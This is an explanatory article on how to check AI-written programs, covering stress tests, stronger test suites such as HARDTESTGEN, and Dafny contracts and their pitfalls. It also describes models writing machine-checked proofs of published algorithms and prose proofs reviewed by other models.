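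OpenAI's o4-mini-high did this on Codeforces 2046B, the smallest-array problem that DeepSeek R1 failed. Zheng and colleagues print the run, in which the model could execute code. The model's slow program generated every array reachable in at most n moves, where n is the array's length, and kept the smallest. Even this program relies on a small argument that n moves are enough because no element needs to move twice.

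The run went through four rules:

1. The first rule kept a block at the end of the array and moved everything before it. o4-mini-high tried it on all 27 arrays of three numbers from 1 to 3. It failed on four of them, including [1, 2, 1], for which the slow program found [1, 1, 3].
2. The second rule kept every element with nothing smaller to its right and moved the others. The code looks different from R1's, but the rule is the same. It gave the right answer on all four arrays that had defeated the first rule. o4-mini-high then tried random arrays of four numbers from 1 to 5, and the rule failed on [5, 2, 1, 4].
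3. The model printed the moves that lead to the better answer, which showed that the 4 has to move too. It added a stopping condition, but the new rule failed on [4, 1, 1, 5] because it also moved elements that tied with the smallest moved one.
4. Changing one `<` to `<=` fixed this. A further 500 random arrays turned up no error.

The last rule is correct. It matches the repaired version of R1's program, which has a short proof. Both models arrived at the same wrong rule, but R1 argued that it worked, while o4-mini-high found an input on which it failed.

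The tests led o4-mini-high to a correct program, but its printed notes contain no proof of the final rule. Late in the run, the notes still left open whether moving an element more than once could help.

Tools probably help on many other problems. OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with a terminal and several attempts per problem, while Zheng and colleagues measured 2334 with ten attempts and no tools. They attribute most of the remaining gap to the tools, but this is a conjecture, since nobody compared the two set-ups directly.

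### How far the small inputs must reach

o4-mini-high checked the second rule on only four of its 27 small arrays before moving on to larger ones. Checking all 27 would not have helped, because R1's rule is right on every array with values from 1 to 3.

To see why, let L be the last element of the array, and let m be the smallest element that R1's rule moves, using its value before the increase of 1. The last element has nothing to its right, so R1 keeps it. Kept elements never decrease from left to right, so L is also the largest of them.

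- If L ≤ m + 1, no kept element is larger than any moved one. The stopping condition that R1 left out would change nothing, and the answer is right.
- If L ≥ m + 2, moving the last element as well would put m + 1 in its place, which is smaller. The answer is wrong.

So the rule fails exactly when L ≥ m + 2. R1 moves an element only if a smaller one follows it, and the smallest possible value is 1, so m is at least 2. The rule can therefore fail only when L is at least 4.

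With three numbers from 1 to 4, a failure requires L = 4 and m = 2, and the 2 needs a 1 after it. The only such array is [2, 1, 4], one of 64. The same reasoning gives the number of failures in other ranges:

| Arrays tested | Number of arrays | R1's rule fails on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 numbers from 1 to 3 | 27 | 0 |
| 10 numbers from 1 to 3 | 59,049 | 0 |
| 3 numbers from 1 to 4 | 64 | 1 |
| 4 numbers from 1 to 5 | 625 | 48 |

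Longer arrays don't help if the values stay too small. In the range that o4-mini-high tried next, almost 8% of arrays expose the error, so a test of 200 random arrays would miss it less than once in a million attempts. By contrast, 64 random draws from the 64 arrays in the third row would miss [2, 1, 4] about 36% of the time. In a range that small, testing every array once is better.

The third rule, which has the mistake about ties, fails on [2, 1, 3]. That array is among the original 27, so testing them would have revealed this error, although it doesn't reveal R1's.

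No single range of test inputs catches every error. The calculation above shows that three numbers from 1 to 4 are enough to expose the error in R1's rule, but it depends on knowing what that error is. A tester who doesn't know has to guess what range to test.

### Programs that pass weak tests

Small inputs also reveal little about speed. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, give the example of a program that must add up the distances from every node in a tree to the root. A naive program walks each path separately. In a random tree of 100,000 nodes, the paths are short and the program needs a few million steps at most. If the tree is a single chain, the program needs about 5 billion. It would pass any number of random tests, because a random tree is almost never a chain.

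The paper reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a widely used problem collection, are wrong. In another collection, CodeContests, 46% of the programs that pass give correct answers but are too slow for the official tests.

To build better tests, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs that generate inputs. One prompt asks for flawed solutions that ignore "some constraints, corner conditions, or data range", and then for inputs on which they fail. If the shortest-stretch problem allowed negative numbers, the two-pointer program would be a natural flawed solution to try.

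The researchers then checked the tests against official verdicts. For each test suite, the table gives the percentage of passing programs that were correct. In TACO, an earlier collection, a model wrote the test inputs directly.

| Author of the programs | Easiest problems, TACO | Easiest problems, new tests | Hardest problems, TACO | Hardest problems, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 96.4 | 95.2 | 17.8 | 55.9 |
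| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 99.2 | 63.3 | 82.4 |
| Human contestants | 96.3 | 93.3 | 62.2 | 64.2 |

The inputs aimed at flawed solutions account for part of the gain, raising the figure from 76.6% to 82.4% for GPT-4o's programs on the hardest problems. However, averaged over all difficulties, human programs that passed the new tests were correct slightly less often than those that passed TACO's (79.1% versus 81.5%), although TACO's tests rejected many more correct programs.

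Passing a test suite is weaker evidence that a program is correct when the model that wrote it is usually wrong, so a suite that is adequate for easy problems can be poor for hard ones. Suppose a suite passes every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If a model solves 900 of 1,000 problems correctly, 905 programs pass and 99% of those are correct. If it solves only 100 correctly, 145 pass and 69% of those are correct.

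Every test also needs an expected output. He et al. took theirs from human-written solutions and kept a test only where two of these solutions agreed. This keeps a model's own mistakes out of the expected outputs, but it works only for problems that someone has already solved. About a third of the problems they collected came without a human-written solution.

Better tests can also improve training. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests as the reward and once with the new tests. Before training, the model solved 56.2% of 105 other problems within ten attempts. It solved 57.1% after training with TACO's tests and 64.8% after training with the new ones. On first attempts, the two trained versions differed by only two or three problems.

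### A contract for the two-pointer search

A machine-checked proof covers every allowed input, including those nobody thought to test. Dafny is a programming language for writing such proofs, with the contract written alongside the code. Lines marked `requires` give the precondition, and lines marked `ensures` give the postcondition. Dafny turns each claim into queries for an automatic solver called Z3, and accepts the program only if Z3 can prove every claim.

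A contract for the shortest-stretch problem could look like this, where `|a|` is the length of the array and `Sum(a, i, j)` adds the numbers from position i up to, but not including, position j:

```
method Shortest(a: seq<int>, s: int) returns (best: int)
  requires s > 0
  requires forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] > 0
  ensures best >= 0
  ensures best > 0 ==>
    exists i :: 0 <= i <= |a| - best && Sum(a, i, i + best) >= s
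  ensures forall i, j ::
    0 <= i < j <= |a| && Sum(a, i, j) >= s ==> 0 < best <= j - i
```

The second `ensures` line means a positive answer is the length of a real stretch that reaches s. The third means that if any stretch reaches s, the answer is positive and at most that stretch's length. Together they require the answer to be 0 when no stretch reaches s.

The programmer, or a model, must also supply the loop invariant. Positivity enters at the same point as in the prose proof, when a stretch starts at a position i that is still inside the window. Dafny has to establish that this stretch falls short of s, given that the whole window does:

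Sum(a, i, right + 1) = Sum(a, left, right + 1) − Sum(a, left, i)

The step is valid only if the last sum is not negative, which follows from the second `requires` line. Without that line, the proof fails. Mentioning positivity in a comment is not enough, because Dafny and Lean both ignore comments.

Dafny can report an error even when a claim is true. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, list possible causes: the invariant may be too weak, a fact may be missing, or the proof may be too large for the solver. They therefore test each invariant on random inputs before trying to prove it.

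One test detects invariants that are true in every real run but too weak to support a proof. It takes a state from a real run, changes it so that the invariant still holds, and executes one pass of the loop. If the invariant is false afterwards, the proof needs a stronger one.

The two-pointer search is a small example. Suppose the invariant omits its third part, the condition that the program has already recorded a qualifying stretch from every position behind the window. Take [2, 2, 2] with s = 4. After the first number, the program really has `left` = 0 and a total of 2, but the weaker invariant also allows an empty window with `left` = 1 and a total of 0. From that state, the next pass adds the second 2, reaches a total of 2 and records nothing, although the first two numbers sum to 4. The third part is therefore necessary, even though no real run reaches that state.

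### Valid proofs about a different problem

Dafny checks a program against its contract, but it can't check whether the contract matches the problem statement, because the statement is in ordinary language. It can therefore accept a program whose contract misstates the problem.

A contract's preconditions may exclude inputs that the problem allows. If the problem allows negative numbers, the contract above is wrong because it excludes them. The proof that the two-pointer program satisfies this contract is still valid, even though the program incorrectly prints 0 for [1, -2, 3]. In the extreme case, two preconditions contradict each other, so no input satisfies both and every program meets the contract.

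The contract may also require too little of the output. Without the third `ensures` line, a program that always returns 0 would pass. For the smallest-array problem, a contract that required only sorted order among the moved elements, as R1's explanation did, would accept R1's program. The right contract would require that no reachable array be smaller than the output.

Speed is a separate omission. The slow method that checks every stretch satisfies the contract above just as well as the two-pointer search.

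Verified-code benchmarks from 2025, such as CLEVER and Verina, score a model's specification separately from its program and proof. One way to test a specification is to give it both right and wrong answers. For [2, 3, 1, 2, 4, 3] and s = 7, the full contract accepts only 2. The version without its last line also accepts 0 and 3.

Testing the contract with a correct program is less effective. Wesselink and colleagues run their programs on random inputs and check the preconditions before each run and the postconditions after it. This can expose a postcondition that is too strict, but not one that is too weak, because a correct output satisfies that too. Inputs that meet a precondition also can't show that it excludes too much. The person who reviews the contract has to find these errors.

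After the review, the researchers lock the contract and every definition it uses, because changing a definition could change the contract's meaning without changing its text. For example, if `Sum` always returned 0, no stretch would reach s, and a program that always returned 0 would satisfy the contract.

Checking a formal proof doesn't check the accompanying prose proof. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025), Le Duc and Liberti have one GPT-5 model write a proof in prose and another look for errors. When the second model accepts the proof, the first translates it into Lean, and a person compares the premises and conclusion of the Lean version with the original theorem. Le Duc and Liberti point out that this establishes only that the Lean proof is valid. The prose could still contain a false step that the translation corrected or avoided.

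Checking whether a written argument holds requires a translation that follows it closely. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) does this for students' mathematics proofs, translating each small step into Lean and then back into ordinary language so the student can see how the system interpreted it. Steps that Lean accepts appear in green, and failed ones in yellow with an error message. Guo and colleagues warn against "silently repairing a flawed argument", because the student would then never learn of the flaw.

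The system also has a separate message for a proof whose steps are all correct but which doesn't reach its conclusion. R1's explanation is of this kind.

### Verified algorithms in 2026

Models can now write long machine-checked proofs about difficult algorithms. Wesselink and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to verify 37 published algorithms in Dafny, mostly on graphs. The files contain about 74,500 lines, including more than 2,300 supporting lemmas. These four show the range:

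| Algorithm | Lines | Lemmas | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 456 | 11 | 1 |
| Edmonds' blossom algorithm | 3,285 | 82 | 1 |
| Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test | 9,731 | 370 | 14 |
| Biconnected components | 6,039 | 134 | 123 |

The triconnectivity test determines whether a network stays connected after the removal of any two points. Wesselink and colleagues know of no earlier machine-checked proof of it. Nineteen of the 37 algorithms took one day, counted from the first written version of the algorithm to the first successful check. The day counts include long periods when work had stalled.

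In the planned workflow, Claude drafts the contract, a person approves it, and Claude then does most of the proof. For Edmonds' algorithm, the paper says the person chose the problem and monitored progress, while Claude developed both the contract and the proof. Taken literally, this description omits the person's review of the contract, on which the result depends. Claude also had a detailed earlier proof to follow, written by other researchers in the proof assistant Isabelle.

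All 37 algorithms are well known, so Claude had probably seen descriptions of them in training. The results show that a model can turn a known argument into a checked proof. They are weaker evidence that it could produce one for a new contest problem, where it must also find the argument. Claude's verification of the new 3SUM algorithm in Lean shows that models can sometimes do both.

*IsaGraphLib* (Abdulaziz, Ammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection in Isabelle, with about 300,000 lines and more than 30 algorithms. People wrote some parts and language models wrote others, and labels in the files show which. The researchers review a model's plan before it starts work, and look for wrong definitions and specifications. They consider it infeasible to read every proof a model writes, because the library's proofs are more than eight times as long as its definitions and specifications.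 The definitions and specifications still need to be read, and could run to some 30,000 lines.

The library also has a faster way to use verification. An unverified program solves the problem and supplies a certificate, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to check. A small verified program then checks the answer. If the check fails, a slower verified program solves the problem again. On 18 families of test problems, this method took at most 3.69 times as long as running the unverified solver alone. The check doesn't show that the solver is correct in general, but it may be enough for a user who needs one right answer.

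### Prose proofs with model reviewers

*Algorithmist*, a system built on GitHub Copilot, instead leaves the proof in prose. Kulkarni (2026), in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II*, describes how some of the system's agents develop an algorithm, a proof and a program, while others review them. One reviewer looks for gaps in the proof, such as unstated assumptions and missing cases. Another checks that the program matches the proof. The authoring agents revise their work in response, and the cycle repeats.

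The system's most decisive result was refuting a proof in a 2020 paper by Gopi and colleagues. The paper gave a method for publishing items from many people's lists without revealing much about any one person. *Algorithmist* found a counterexample with only three items, and a separate test then showed that an implementation did not provide the claimed privacy.

Anyone can check that result by working through three items by hand, but relying on the reviewers' approval of a proof requires trusting them. Kulkarni compares their approval to human peer review, which makes errors less likely but can't rule them out, as the published proof illustrates. In tests by Kong and colleagues, even the strictest model accepted more than a quarter of invalid proofs. Several reviewers may catch more errors, but their agreement adds little if they all tend to miss the same ones.

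Unlike machine-checked proofs, prose proofs don't require anyone to translate the problem into a formal language, and a reader can follow the main idea. Kulkarni suggests that coding agents should write a prose proof before the program, and that it could later serve as a plan for a formal proof. But GPT-4o solved fewer contest problems when it had to write a proof first.

### Costs and the work left to people

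A stress test needs a second program and a few lines of code to generate inputs. The tests by He and colleagues cost about $0.23 per problem in OpenAI fees and also used existing human solutions.

Machine-checked proofs take much longer to write than to check. Dafny checks all 37 algorithms in about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, but Claude and its supervisors needed between one day and four months for each. Comparing formal statements with the original problems can also take longer than people expect. In November 2025, Le Duc and Liberti were still making that comparison and asked readers not to treat any of their proofs as correct yet.

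Each method leaves a different judgement to people:

| Method | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|
| Stress test | Whether the slow program is right, and whether the inputs reach far enough |
| Large test suite | Whether it contains an input that would expose this particular error |
| Machine-checked proof | Whether the contract matches the problem |
| Prose proof with model reviewers | Whether the proof is valid |

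The third judgement is often the easiest for a contest problem, because a reader can compare the seven lines of the contract above with the problem statement in a few minutes. In an ordinary software project, where nobody has written down all the assumptions, agreeing on the contract may be most of the work.

Machine-checked proofs can also be hard to learn from. Wesselink and colleagues list readability as a problem for future work, and Abdulaziz and colleagues used models to rewrite proofs that had already passed Isabelle's checks. In one case, the rewriting raised the share of lemmas with a one-step proof from 38% to 69%. This gave a person who wanted to improve the algorithm a better chance of seeing why it worked, though it did not make the theorems more certain.
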